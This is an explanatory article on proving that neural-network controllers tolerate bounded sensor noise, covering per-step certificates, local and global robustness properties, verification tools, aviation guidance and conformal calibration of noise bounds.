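# Certifying that a learned controller tolerates sensor noise, and what such certificates leave open

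## A learned controller, its sensors and the feedback loop

A learned controller is a function, usually a neural network, that turns sensor readings into actions, such as motor commands for a drone, joint voltages for a robot arm or a steering angle for a car. An algorithm fits this function to data, rather than a person writing it by hand. In machine learning it is usually called a *policy*. Sensor readings always contain small errors, so anyone who puts the controller on a real machine has reason to ask how wrong its actions can get. A *per-step certificate* answers a narrow version of that question. It is a mathematical proof that sensor errors no larger than a stated noise bound ε change the action at a single moment by no more than a stated output tolerance δ.

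The question of whether learned controllers tolerate sensor noise arose because researchers found, from 2013 on, that neural networks can react sharply to input changes too small for a person to notice. Meanwhile, engineers were putting the same kind of network into control loops, where the inputs come from imperfect sensors and the outputs move machines.

### The parts of the loop

Control engineers call the machine under control the *plant*. Its *state* is the set of quantities that determine how it will move next. For a pendulum, these are the angle and the angular velocity. The angle alone is not enough, because a pendulum pointing straight down may be at rest or at the fastest point of its swing. The controller usually works from an *observation* rather than the state itself. The observation is either the raw sensor readings or the output of a state estimator, a program that merges many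 readings into one best guess. *Observation noise* is the difference between the observation and the true value.

Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, write the arrangement in discrete time steps. With t for the step, it comes to three equations:

- x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), w(t))
- y(t) = h(x(t), v(t))
- u(t) = π(y(t))

Here x is the state, u the action, y the observation and π the controller. The function f gives the plant's equations of motion, and h describes the sensors. The term w is a disturbance, such as a gust of wind, and v is the measurement noise. The equations form a *feedback* loop because the action changes the next state, which changes the next observation, which determines the next action.

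The parts of a real feedback loop can run at different rates. In *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) describe a four-rotor drone whose object detector processes about 30 camera frames a second. Its map updates twice a second, its trajectory planner runs at 10 cycles a second, and its flight controller runs at 200. The flight controller therefore issues 12,000 actions a minute, each computed from an inexact observation.

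Reinforcement learning uses different terms for the same loop. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook on the subject, Sutton and Barto use agent, environment and action where engineers use controller, plant and control signal. They count anything the agent cannot change at will as part of the environment, including a robot's own motors and sensing hardware. This boundary is convenient for studying noise because it places the error on the plant's side, and the controller has to take it as given.

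Feedback can hold up a machine that would otherwise fall over, but it also lets sensor errors affect the machine's motion. If the machine ran without using its sensor readings, errors in those readings would have no effect on how it moves.

### How a controller is learned

In *reinforcement learning*, an engineer defines a reward, a number that is high when things go well, and an algorithm adjusts the network's weights to raise the expected total reward over time. Schoellig and colleagues illustrate this with a pole hinged to a cart. The controller can push the cart left, push it right or not push it. The reward is highest when the pole is upright and turning slowly and the cart is near the middle of its track. The algorithm starts with poor actions and observes the resulting rewards. It needs many trials, so engineers usually run most of them in a simulator.

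Learned controllers can be small, fast and very good. According to the review *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026), a network that Hwangbo and colleagues published in 2017 computes motor commands directly from a drone's state in 7 microseconds, and steadies the drone even after someone throws it upside down at 5 metres per second. The controller in *How to Model Your Crazyflie Brushless* (2026), which flies a small research drone, has just four hidden layers of 32 neurons each.

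*Imitation learning* trains a controller from an expert's behaviour instead of a reward. Behaviour cloning, its simplest form, fits a network to recorded pairs of observation and action. The expert may be a person or a slower controller that solves an optimisation problem at every step. In the second case, the network serves as a fast approximation to the slower controller.

Both training methods judge the network by an average, over rewards in reinforcement learning and over recorded pairs in behaviour cloning. Neither average limits how steeply the output may change between neighbouring inputs. In their table of methods, Schoellig and colleagues list the closed-loop guarantee of reinforcement learning without a plant model as "none intrinsic". For behaviour cloning, the survey *Physical AI* (2026) warns that a low error on the demonstrations does not ensure success in the loop, because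 a slightly misaligned grasp, for example, can lead to observations that the demonstrations never contained. Any guarantee therefore has to come from extra terms in the training or from an analysis of the finished network.

### An example with one number

Most of the ideas can be followed on a plant whose state is a single number x, say the distance in metres by which a vehicle has drifted from its lane:

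x(t+1) = 1.1 x(t) + u(t)

Left alone, with u = 0, the drift grows by 10 percent at each step. After 50 steps it is 117 times what it was. The controller pushes back in proportion to the drift it measures:

u(t) = −k (x(t) + n(t))

The number k is the *gain*, and n(t) is the observation noise, of size at most ε. A neural network would replace this straight line with a curve, and the fixed gain k stands in for the curve's varying slope.

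Suppose first that the sensor is perfect, so n = 0. Substituting the second equation into the first gives x(t+1) = (1.1 − k) x(t), so x(t) = (1.1 − k)^t x(0). The state shrinks towards zero exactly when 1.1 − k is between −1 and 1, that is, when k is between 0.1 and 2.1. If k is below 0.1, the push is too weak to cancel the plant's own growth, and if k is above 2.1, the push is so strong that the vehicle overshoots to the other side and ends up further out than it began. If k is exactly 0.1 or 2.1, the drift stays the same size.

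With a perfect sensor, the action is −kx, and with noise it is −kx − kn. These differ by kn, and since n is at most ε in size, the noise changes the action by at most kε. An error of exactly ε changes it by that much, so no smaller bound holds. This is a complete per-step certificate, with δ = kε.

| Gain k | Factor 1.1 − k | State without noise | Largest change in the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.05 | grows 5% a step | 0.05ε |
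| 0.2 | 0.9 | shrinks 10% a step | 0.2ε |
| 1.1 | 0 | zero after one step | 1.1ε |
| 2.0 | −0.9 | shrinks 10% a step, changing sides | 2.0ε |
| 2.2 | −1.1 | grows 10% a step, changing sides | 2.2ε |

The third and last columns show a trade-off. A gain near zero makes the action almost immune to noise, but stabilising the plant requires k above 0.1, so no stabilising controller of this form can reduce δ to 0.1ε. With noise, the loop becomes x(t+1) = (1.1 − k) x(t) − k n(t). The last term adds new noise at every step, so the effects can build up.

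### How to measure an error

With one sensor, the size of an error n is |n|. With several sensors, it can be measured in more than one way. If three readings are off by 0.01, −0.01 and 0.01, the *largest component* of the error in absolute value is 0.01, and its *Euclidean length*, the square root of the sum of squares, is about 0.017. Limiting the largest component to ε allows every error inside a box, while limiting the length to ε allows only the errors inside a ball that fits within that box.

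The choice of how to measure noise hardly matters with three sensor readings, but it matters a great deal with images. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, studied networks that play Atari games from four stacked frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 inputs. A change of ε in every pixel has a Euclidean length of 168ε, so a noise limit of 0.001 on each pixel is very different from a limit of 0.001 on the Euclidean length. They also tried limiting the sum of the absolute changes, which permits large changes to a few pixels. In Pong, the most damaging change under that limit painted a false ball below the real one.

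The worst error also depends on the measure. Suppose a controller multiplies its d readings by gains k₁ to k_d and adds the results. If the limit applies to the largest component, the worst error moves every reading by ε, with all the changes pushing the action the same way, and the action shifts by ε(|k₁| + … + |k_d|). If the limit applies to the Euclidean length, the action shifts by at most ε√(k₁² + … + k_d²). For a single reading, both formulas give kε again.

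Schoellig and colleagues describe two ways to model noise. It can be random, following a probability distribution, or it can be bounded, taking any value within a bounded set. The most common random model, the bell curve, has no largest value. Under this model, 0.27 percent of independent readings have an error more than three standard deviations from the average, or roughly one every two seconds at 200 readings a second. When noise has no limit, one can only prove statements that hold with high probability. *Beyond Bounded Noise* (Brändle, Chatzikiriakos and colleagues, 2026) gives a result of this type for the related task of estimating a plant's parameters.

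The bounded model assumes less about how errors arise. It covers both errors that vary between readings and errors that never change. Constant errors are common. In training their Crazyflie controller, the researchers added random offsets of up to 15 degrees to the measured attitude, to imitate a drone whose level reference does not match that of the motion-tracking system. Such a misalignment persists from one reading to the next, so averaging will not remove it. The two models can also be combined. *Probabilistic Optimal Estimation and Filtering under Uncertainty* (2012) discusses noise that is random but confined to a set, with the uniform distribution as the simple case. It acknowledges that worst-case bounds are more pessimistic than statistical ones, but defends them as a guard against a case that may be unlikely.

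### What a proof adds to a test

The usual way to test whether a controller tolerates noise is to add noise and measure how well it performs. *Learning to Fly* (2026) did this with drones that follow a target by camera. At one level of visual noise, two controllers trained by reinforcement learning lost 25 and 27 percent of their reward and survived more than 97 percent of the time. Two classical controllers lost 37 and 39 percent and survived about 85 to 87 percent of the time. These results favour the learned controllers, but they cover only the noise samples drawn in the experiment, at that one level.

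*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed that accuracy under random noise can be a badly misleading measure of how much noise a network tolerates. The networks recognised handwritten digits in images with pixel values from 0 to 1. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hard for a person to read, but 51 percent of the networks' answers were still correct. Changes about a sixteenth of that size, chosen by an optimisation procedure to do the most harm, reduced accuracy to zero. Szegedy and colleagues described the harmful inputs as lying in "pockets" that random sampling around an image is unlikely to hit.

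Learned controllers can also tolerate random noise better than noise chosen to do harm. Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, added random noise to every frame seen by a network that had learned to play Pong. Noise of up to 0.02 per pixel made little difference. When they instead moved each pixel in the direction calculated to do more harm, changes of 0.001 to 0.005 were enough to defeat the network. Huang and colleagues found that changes of 0.001 often cut a game-playing network's score by half or more. A change of 0.001 vanishes when the image is stored with the usual 256 levels of brightness, so this result is better evidence of how sharply the networks respond to small input changes than of how noise from a real camera would affect them.

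Simple arithmetic explains much of the gap. If a controller adds up d readings with equal gains, and each reading has an independent error uniform between −ε and ε, random errors largely cancel, but in the worst case they all push the action in the same direction. The worst shift in the action is then √(3d) times the typical random one. That factor is about 73 for the 42-by-42-pixel frames of Kos and Song, and 6 for a drone controller with a dozen inputs, which is still a substantial difference. Drawing more random samples does little to find the worst case when there are many inputs, because the share of draws that come within 10 percent of it falls from one in ten with one input to about one in 110 billion with twelve.

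At 200 steps a second, a draw that bad would come up about once in 17 years if sensor errors were independent from one reading to the next and from one sensor to another. That would be a strong reason not to design for it, but sensor errors often aren't independent. A bent bracket or a warm circuit board can shift several readings at once and keep them shifted. Such an error can lie close to the worst direction, and a test that draws each component separately will almost never try it.

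*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two methods that improve on random sampling. *Falsification* deliberately searches for an input that violates the requirement, as Kos and Song did. It is good at finding faults, but failing to find one does not prove that none exists. *Verification* either proves that the requirement holds in every allowed case or produces a counterexample. *Neural Network Verification in Control* (Everett, 2021) describes how to verify a network by passing the whole set of possible inputs through its layers and bounding the set of outputs, which takes substantial computation.

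In the one-number example, a single line proves the guarantee for every state x and every error n with |n| ≤ ε: |−k(x + n) + kx| = k|n| ≤ kε. No finite list of trials could cover all those cases. The guarantee holds only if the sensor error stays within ε. With k = 1.1 and ε = 0.01, the certificate limits the change in the action to 0.011, but a sensor error of 0.03 changes it by 0.033. The certificate also covers only one step at a time, so it does not show that the controller steers well over many steps. The inequality also holds for k = 0.05, a gain at which the vehicle leaves its lane even with a perfect sensor.

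## Stating what it means for the output to change only slightly

The inequality for the one-number controller held at every state because a straight line has the same slope everywhere. A neural network's slope varies from state to state, so anyone stating the property has to decide where it must hold. They also have to decide how to compare two actions.

### One reading at a time

The *local* form fixes one reading y₀, the one a perfect sensor would give, and covers only its neighbourhood:

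- for every y with ‖y − y₀‖ ≤ ε: ‖π(y) − π(y₀)‖ ≤ δ

The double bars stand for the chosen measure of size, which may differ between readings and actions.

In *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation*, Bukhari, Flinkow and colleagues (2024) specified exactly this property for a small robotic car on a track of Lego road plates, measuring the changes in both input and output by their largest component. Their network takes a greyscale image of 112 by 112 pixels and returns the coordinates of the centre of the track, which the car's software uses to drive the motors. Despite the paper's title, none of the tools they tried proved the property. One returned "unknown", two did not support the network's operations and another stopped with an error. A separate tool computed output bounds for a single image. With ε = 0.001 on the normalised pixel values, the bounds on the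 horizontal coordinate were 9 and 107, and with ε = 0.01 they spanned the whole image. Bukhari and colleagues took this as a sign that the network is sensitive, which may be right, but a tool that overestimates the range would give equally wide bounds for a less sensitive network.

### Actions chosen from a list

Some controllers pick from a short list of actions. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) studied an early neural-network prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The prototype consists of 45 networks. Each takes five inputs describing the two aircraft and outputs a score for each of five possible advisories. These include "clear of conflict", meaning the aircraft can stay on course, and weak or strong turns. The prototype selects the advisory with the lowest score.

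There is no obvious distance between "weak left" and "clear of conflict", so the property requires the choice to stay the same. Writing s_a(y) for the score of advisory a:

- for every y with ‖y − y₀‖ ≤ ε: the a with the lowest s_a(y) is the a with the lowest s_a(y₀)

Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall (2025), in *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT*, give the same definition, taking the class with the highest score as the network's output. They note that a threshold on the distance between outputs adapts the definition to continuous outputs.

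Katz and colleagues tested one ACAS Xu network at five arbitrary readings, with noise bounds of 0.1, 0.075, 0.05, 0.025 and 0.01. At three of the readings, no error within 0.1 changed the advisory. At the other two, some error within 0.05 changed it, but none within 0.025 did. Larger bounds took far longer to check. For one reading, the proof took 6 seconds at 0.01 and about four hours at 0.1.

A bound on how far noise can move the scores can also be used to show that the choice stays the same. Suppose the controller chooses the advisory with the lowest score, the next lowest score is higher by g, and noise moves each score by at most δ. In the worst case, the chosen advisory's score rises by δ and another's falls by δ, so the choice cannot change if g is greater than 2δ.

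### Controllers that draw actions at random

Reinforcement learning often produces a *stochastic* policy, one that draws its action from a probability distribution π(·|y). Random variation lets the algorithm try different actions during training. Two draws can differ even when the reading is identical, so the property has to compare distributions. For a list of actions, a common choice is the *total variation distance*:

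- for every y with ‖y − y₀‖ ≤ ε: ½ Σ_a |π(a|y) − π(a|y₀)| ≤ δ

Here δ is a probability, the upper limit on how much noise can change the chance of any action or group of actions. This differs from requiring that the most likely action stay the same. If noise changes the probabilities of left and right from 51 and 49 percent to 49 and 51, the most likely action changes even though the distance is only 0.02. If noise changes them from 99 and 1 percent to 51 and 49, the distance is 0.48, but left is still the most likely action.

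Total variation works less well for continuous actions such as a steering angle. Suppose the controller draws the angle from a bell curve and noise shifts the curve's centre by 0.1 degrees. If the standard deviation is 1 degree, the total variation distance is about 0.04. If the standard deviation is 0.01 degrees, the curves barely overlap and the distance is almost 1, although the car steers only 0.1 degrees differently. The *Wasserstein distance*, the average distance by which probability must move to turn one distribution into the other, is 0.1 degrees in both cases and is easier to relate to the car's steering. If engineers switch off the randomness after training and always use the centre of the curve, the ordinary local form applies again.

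### All readings at once

The *global* form lets both readings vary over the whole input domain Y:

- for all y and y′ in Y with ‖y − y′‖ ≤ ε: ‖π(y) − π(y′)‖ ≤ δ

A tiny network from Wang, Huang and Zhu, in *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding*, shows how it differs from the local form. It has two inputs a and b, each between −1 and 1, and two hidden units:

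- h₁ = max(0, a + 0.5b)
- h₂ = max(0, −0.5a + b)
- output = max(0, h₁ − h₂)

With ε = 0.1 on each input, the smallest valid δ depends on where one looks.

| a | b | Output | Largest change in the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The global bound is the worst of these over the entire domain, 0.2. Someone who tested only the first point would have reported that the network was completely insensitive.

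A *Lipschitz bound* is stronger still. It requires ‖π(y) − π(y′)‖ ≤ L‖y − y′‖ for all pairs of readings, however far apart, and the smallest L that works is the Lipschitz constant. It gives δ = Lε for every noise bound, so an engineer who replaces a sensor with a noisier one needs no new proof. The tiny network has L = 2 when we measure input changes by their largest component, and the one-number controller has L = k.

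For actions chosen from a list, no useful controller satisfies the global form. If a network issues two different advisories over a connected range of readings, a boundary separates them, and readings on either side of it can be arbitrarily close together. The global property of Katz and colleagues compares scores instead of chosen actions. Continuous controllers can have a milder version of this problem. A car heading straight for a post should steer clearly left or clearly right, and a controller that does so must change its output steeply somewhere between the readings that send it left and those that send it right, which a small global δ would rule out.

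The global form is also much harder to prove. For the local form, π(y₀) is a known number, so a solver needs only one copy of the network and searches for a reading near y₀ whose output is too far from that number. In the global form neither reading is known, so Katz and colleagues use two copies of the network, give them inputs that may differ by at most ε, and search for a pair whose outputs differ by more than δ. If no such pair exists, the property holds.

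Using one copy of the network would take less computation, but it would not track which outputs belong to neighbouring inputs. The tiny network's output ranges from 0 to 1.25 over its whole domain. That range alone shows only that two neighbouring readings give outputs at most 1.25 apart, which is six times the true maximum.

The second copy makes the problem harder because it doubles the number of hidden units. Each unit in these networks is a *ReLU*, which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so a solver may have to check two cases per unit. A network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases, and two copies have up to 2⁶⁰⁰. In a small neighbourhood, many units stay in one case, so the solver can skip the other, but over the full domain far fewer do. Katz and colleagues managed global proofs only for small networks. Wang and colleagues later timed the Reluplex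 solver on the global problem. It took 2 seconds for a network of 8 neurons, 130 seconds for 12 and 8 hours for 16, and it did not finish within a day for 32. Their own method is not exact, but for the 32-neuron network it took 5 seconds to find a valid bound about 40 percent larger than the true one.

### Choosing the readings, the units and the direction

Most published proofs are local, so engineers have to choose which inputs to centre them on. With camera images, nobody can write down the set of all images that show a track. As Bukhari and colleagues point out, engineers therefore usually verify at images they already have and get no real guarantee for new ones.

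When a controller's inputs are a few physical quantities, local proofs can cover the whole domain. One can divide the domain into boxes of half-width ε and prove the local property at each centre with a noise bound of 2ε. Any true reading is then within ε of some centre and the noisy reading is within 2ε of the same centre, so the actions for the two readings differ by at most 2δ. However, this can require a very large number of boxes. Five inputs, each scaled to a range of width 1, with ε = 0.01, require 50⁵ boxes, or about 312 million. At one second per proof, one processor would take about ten years.

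Another possibility is to run a local proof during operation, centred on the noisy reading. This is logically sound because the true reading lies within ε of the noisy one. Wang and colleagues do a global analysis in advance because they consider such checks typically too computationally demanding to run for every input.

Using a single ε for all sensors also involves an implicit choice about units. Suppose a network's inputs include a distance of up to 60,000 feet and a heading of up to 360 degrees, both scaled to a range of width 1. A noise bound of 0.01 then allows an error of 600 feet in the distance and 3.6 degrees in the heading, but the two instruments' errors need not be in that proportion. It is better to give each sensor its own bound, |yᵢ − y₀ᵢ| ≤ εᵢ, in its own unit, and convert to the network's scale afterwards. An input that the computer knows exactly, such as its own previous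 command, gets εᵢ = 0. The other bounds have to come from measured errors.

The tolerance on the action need not be symmetric either. When a car approaches an obstacle, braking a little harder than planned mostly affects comfort, while braking less may cause a crash. The property can therefore allow a larger δ for harder braking than for weaker braking. Sometimes only an upper or a lower limit is needed, and that limit need not depend on π(y₀). One ACAS Xu property, which Lemesle and colleagues use as an example, covers an intruder that is far away and much slower than the aircraft. It sets separate limits on the distance and the two speeds, and requires the score for "clear of conflict" to be at most 1,500.

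### How large a change the machine can absorb

The tolerance δ should depend on the plant and on the hardware that carries out the action, because the network itself provides no basis for choosing it. A motor driver with 256 levels cannot reproduce a change much smaller than one level, so there is little point in proving a tighter tolerance. If the driver clips commands at some maximum, actions should be compared after clipping, because only the clipped commands reach the machine.

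In the lane-keeping example, the action adds directly to the drift, so changing the action by δ moves the vehicle's next position by δ. If the vehicle may miss its planned position by at most 5 centimetres after one step, δ is 5 centimetres. A limit for a longer drive depends on how the deviations accumulate.

Wang and colleagues derived the allowed change in output from such a longer-term requirement. In their simulation, a car follows another at a distance that must stay between 0.5 and 1.9. A network estimates the distance from a camera image, and a simple linear controller sets the car's motion from the estimate. Their analysis of the car's dynamics showed that the car stays safe if the estimate is never off by more than 0.14. On their dataset, the network was wrong by up to 0.0730 even with clean images, which left 0.0670 for the effect of noise. They certified that changing each pixel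 value by up to 2/255 would shift the estimate by at most 0.0568, which is within that allowance. In simulation, deliberately harmful pixel changes of that size never pushed the error past 0.14, while changes of 5/255 did, and changes of 10/255 led to unsafe states.

This is a good way to set δ, because 0.0670 has a physical meaning. The 0.0730 is the weaker term in the sum because it is the largest error found in a set of images, and another image could produce a larger one.

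### A controller that ignores its sensors

A controller that always outputs the same action passes every version of the property with δ = 0, and its Lipschitz constant is zero, because sensor error cannot affect its output. In the lane-keeping example, a controller that always outputs u = 0 never corrects the drift, yet it would rank best if controllers were judged by δ alone.

The reason is that the property compares the controller with itself. Let u*(y₀) be the action that would have been right. Then

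- ‖π(y) − u*(y₀)‖ ≤ ‖π(y) − π(y₀)‖ + ‖π(y₀) − u*(y₀)‖

A per-step certificate bounds the first term on the right by δ. It does not bound the second term, which is the controller's error with a perfect sensor. Wang and colleagues had to add the same two terms for their distance estimate.

The second term can be large in practice. Katz and colleagues checked whether one ACAS Xu network, given a large vertical separation and a previous advisory of "weak left", would always output either "clear of conflict" or "weak left" again. They found an input for which it gave neither, contradicting the lookup table the network was meant to reproduce. A local robustness test centred on that input could still succeed, since it would only show that nearby readings produce the same wrong advisory.

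A separate correctness requirement closes the gap if someone can write it down. The lookup table makes this possible for ACAS Xu, and Lemesle and colleagues describe a property that requires the network's decision always to be one the table allows. They explain that this is rarely possible because engineers usually lack a full definition of the right output for every input, which is why they trained a network in the first place.

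### The wording in aviation guidance

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, separates the two requirements in the guidance on machine learning that it published in March 2024, Issue 02 of its concept paper. Its definition of a model's *stability* is close to the global form. It speaks of "keeping input-output relations of the model under small perturbations" and gives a formula:

- ‖x′ − x‖ < δ ⇒ ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ < ε, where x, x′ ∈ X

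The letters are reversed, with δ for the input and ε for the output, as in the papers by Katz and Wang and their colleagues.

The formula is a meaningful requirement only when δ and ε have specific values. If it required only that some δ exist for each ε, any ordinary neural network on a bounded input range would satisfy it, because such networks are continuous. EASA leaves the values to the applicant, who must set "acceptable levels" for stability before training. The perturbation's size should be representative of the *operational design domain*, the range of conditions for which the component is designed. The guidance does not specify how to measure that size.

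EASA defines *robustness* as a system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under all foreseeable conditions". For the machine-learning component, these include rare combinations of conditions, inputs unlike the training data, and inputs chosen to cause failure. A controller that always gives the same output would meet the stability formula with any ε, but it would not be robust by this definition because it has no performance to maintain.

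Under EASA's text, applicants must verify stability across the whole operational design domain, for both the trained model and the version that runs on the aircraft's hardware. EASA expects them to use "verification cases" that include fluctuations such as sensor noise, so it does not require a mathematical proof. EASA calls formal methods promising for the robustness objective but says they "appear to be limited to local evaluations". The text also excludes systems that keep learning in operation, which suits per-step certificates, since a proof about one set of weights does not carry over to another.

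Issue 02 did not cover reinforcement learning. EASA (2026) has since released a Proposed Issue 03 that covers it, as well as "advanced automation" in which a human may not be present. EASA took comments on the proposal until 12 August 2026. None of this is binding yet. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) describes the proposed issue as support for future rulemaking. Rulemaking is further along in a separate document, the detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness that EASA proposed in November 2025 in response to the EU's AI Act.

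## Setting the noise bound from measured sensor error

To set ε, an engineer has to compare the sensor's readings with something much more accurate. A simulator provides the true state exactly. On a real machine, the reference may be a motion-tracking system or a set of positions that someone has surveyed. The procedure then has five steps:

1. Record readings and true values together, in the conditions in which the controller will work.
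2. Subtract one from the other and plot the errors for each channel, meaning each separate quantity that the controller receives.
3. Choose a *coverage*, the fraction of errors that the bound should contain.
4. Sort the errors by absolute size and find the value that this fraction of them does not exceed. Statisticians call this value a *quantile*.
5. Raise the bound somewhat, because a limited number of recordings gives only an estimate of the true quantile.

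It is best to inspect the plots before any calculation, because a quantile combines different kinds of error into one number. If the errors centre on a value other than zero, the sensor has a constant bias. If they grow during the recording, it drifts. A separate cluster far from the rest often comes from lost readings.

### Conformal prediction

Suppose the engineer has 1,000 measured errors in one channel and wants a coverage of 99 percent. The 990th smallest error is the obvious bound, but on average it is slightly too small. *Conformal prediction* corrects for this, and Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, explain how to use it in control. With K measured errors and an accepted failure rate α, which is 1 minus the coverage, the rule is:

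- ε = the p-th smallest error, where p = ⌈(K + 1)(1 − α)⌉

The brackets mean rounding up. Here (K + 1)(1 − α) is 1,001 × 0.99 = 990.99, so p is 991.

The proof doesn't assume that the errors follow a bell curve. If the next error comes from the same source as the 1,000 already measured, and the order of the errors carries no information, then it is equally likely to take any place from 1 to 1,001 when all of them are sorted from smallest to largest. It stays within the bound if it takes one of the first 991 places, and the chance of that is 991/1,001, or just over 99 percent.

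If p is larger than K, the rule gives no finite bound. A finite bound therefore needs at least (1 − α)/α measured errors, which is 99 for 99 percent coverage and 9,999 for 99.99 percent.

The 99 percent coverage is an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have collected. With 1,000 errors, about 46 percent of sets give a bound whose true coverage is below 99 percent. An engineer who wants more confidence has to use a larger error from the list as the bound. The table assumes independent errors with a continuous distribution.

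| Error used as ε, out of 1,000 | Average coverage | Coverage that 95% of calibration sets reach |
|---|---|---|
| 990th smallest | 98.9% | 98.3% |
| 991st (conformal rule) | 99.0% | 98.4% |
| 996th | 99.5% | 99.1% |
| Largest | 99.9% | 99.7% |

So the margin in step 5 means using the 996th error instead of the 990th. Lindemann and colleagues also give simpler formulas for the margin, but these need more data. The one based on Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far a sample average strays from the true average, needs about 15,000 errors to give a finite bound at 99 percent coverage and 95 percent confidence.

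*Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (Akella, Ubellacker and Ames, 2022) uses the largest sampled difference between a simple model's predictions and the motion of real robots as a bound on that difference. The largest of N independent samples covers at least a fraction c of the distribution they were drawn from, with confidence 1 − c^N.

With several channels, the engineer usually wants all the bounds to hold at once. One way to do this is to scale the errors to comparable units and apply the rule to the largest error across the channels. Lindemann and colleagues do this for a simulated robot that must come within 0.6 of two locations it knows only from noisy sensors. They compute ε from the larger of the two errors and plan a path that passes within 0.6 − ε of each measured location. For a target of 95 percent, the bound held in 96.3, 94.7 and 95.7 percent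 of 500 repetitions with 100, 500 and 1,000 calibration samples, respectively.

### The exchangeability assumption

The proof assumes that the new error is equally likely to take any place in the sorted list. This holds if the errors are *exchangeable*, meaning that reordering them does not change the probability of the sequence. Independent errors from one fixed distribution are exchangeable, but errors from calibration and deployment often aren't, because the conditions differ.

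A noise bound calibrated in one set of conditions may not hold in another. Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024), in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, studied an aircraft that steers by camera along a simulated runway. They varied the time of day (morning, evening or night) and the cloud (clear or overcast), since both can change the camera image at a given position. A bound calibrated on clear mornings has no guarantee for overcast nights. Calibrating on an equal mix of all six conditions gives a guarantee for the mix, but not for each condition. If 99 percent of errors overall fall within the bound and all the larger errors occur on overcast nights, only 94 percent of errors on those nights fall within it.

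The controller also affects which errors occur, because it determines where the machine goes and therefore what the sensors detect. Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019) point out in *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* that when engineers use data collected with one controller to build another, the distribution of observations will differ between the two controllers. Anyone who retrains a controller to make it less sensitive to noise should therefore measure the errors again with the new controller in the loop.

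### The taxiing aircraft

Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, used measured errors in a proof about an entire taxiing run. Their aircraft moves along a runway at 5 metres per second with a camera on its wing. From each image, a neural network estimates the distance p from the centreline in metres and the heading error θ in radians. A fixed formula then sets the rate of turn:

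- u = tan(−0.013 p̂ − 0.44 θ̂)

The hats mark estimates. The learned network acts as the sensor, so its errors are the observation noise. For small angles, a 1-metre error in p̂ changes the rate of turn by about 0.74 degrees per second, and a 1-degree error in θ̂ changes it by 0.44 degrees per second.

Lin and colleagues measured the network's errors on test images from the flight simulator X-Plane and used them to set error bounds for the two estimates at increasing levels of coverage. For each pair of bounds, they used Hamilton-Jacobi reachability to compute the states from which the worst allowed errors could push the aircraft off the runway (10 metres or more from the centreline) within 20 seconds. They proved that the aircraft's starting state, on the centreline and pointing straight ahead, was safe up to a coverage of 0.9968, but at 0.997 it was no longer safe.

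This is a strong result for errors within the bounds, which may stay constant or change in any way over the 20 seconds. The figure of 0.9968 is the share of measured errors that the bounds contain, not the probability of a safe run, and it includes no margin for the limited number of test images. If the bound for each estimate contains 0.9968 of that estimate's errors, the share of images for which both bounds hold could be as low as 0.9936.

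On a test set of ten thousand images, 0.9968 and 0.997 differ by two errors. Those two images would decide whether the proof succeeds, so it would be unwise to put much weight on the last digit.

### Coverage over a whole run

Suppose the camera takes 10 images a second, so a 20-second run has 200 images. If each image has a 99.68 percent chance of having an error within the bound, independently of the others, the chance that all 200 do is 0.9968²⁰⁰, or about 53 percent. So even though the bound covers nearly every image, almost half the runs fall outside the proof's assumptions. Those runs may still succeed, but the proof does not guarantee it.

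Consecutive images look alike, so their errors are probably correlated. Correlation doesn't change the average of 0.64 bad images per run, but it changes how the bad images are distributed across runs.

| Pattern of errors | Runs with no bad image | Bad images in an affected run |
|---|---|---|
| Never two bad images in one run | 36% | 1 |
| Independent | 53% | 1.4 on average |
| Each error lasts 2 seconds | 97% | about 20 on average |
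| Each error lasts the whole run | 99.7% | 200 |

When errors last longer, problems are less frequent but more severe. Suppose the aircraft is on the centreline and pointing straight ahead, and the network's estimate of its position is wrong by 10 metres. An error lasting a tenth of a second turns the aircraft by about 0.7 degrees, while one lasting two seconds turns it by about 10 degrees, even though the controller uses the heading estimate to counter the turn.

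Chakraborty and Bansal (2022), in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, found that the network's estimates were especially poor when the aircraft was near the runway's edge and facing away from the centreline, because less of the runway was then in the camera's view. These errors are likely to persist, since an aircraft in that position stays there for a while and the poor estimates can steer it further out.

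The *union bound* gives a guarantee for the whole run without requiring knowledge of the correlation between errors. The chance that at least one of T steps fails is at most the sum of the T separate chances, so a failure rate of α/T per step keeps the rate for the whole run at or below α. To cover 95 percent of 200-step runs, each step needs 99.975 percent coverage, for which the conformal rule needs at least 3,999 measured errors. If the errors are independent, this is only slightly stricter than the exact requirement of 99.974 percent, but if they are strongly correlated, the resulting noise bound can be much larger than necessary.

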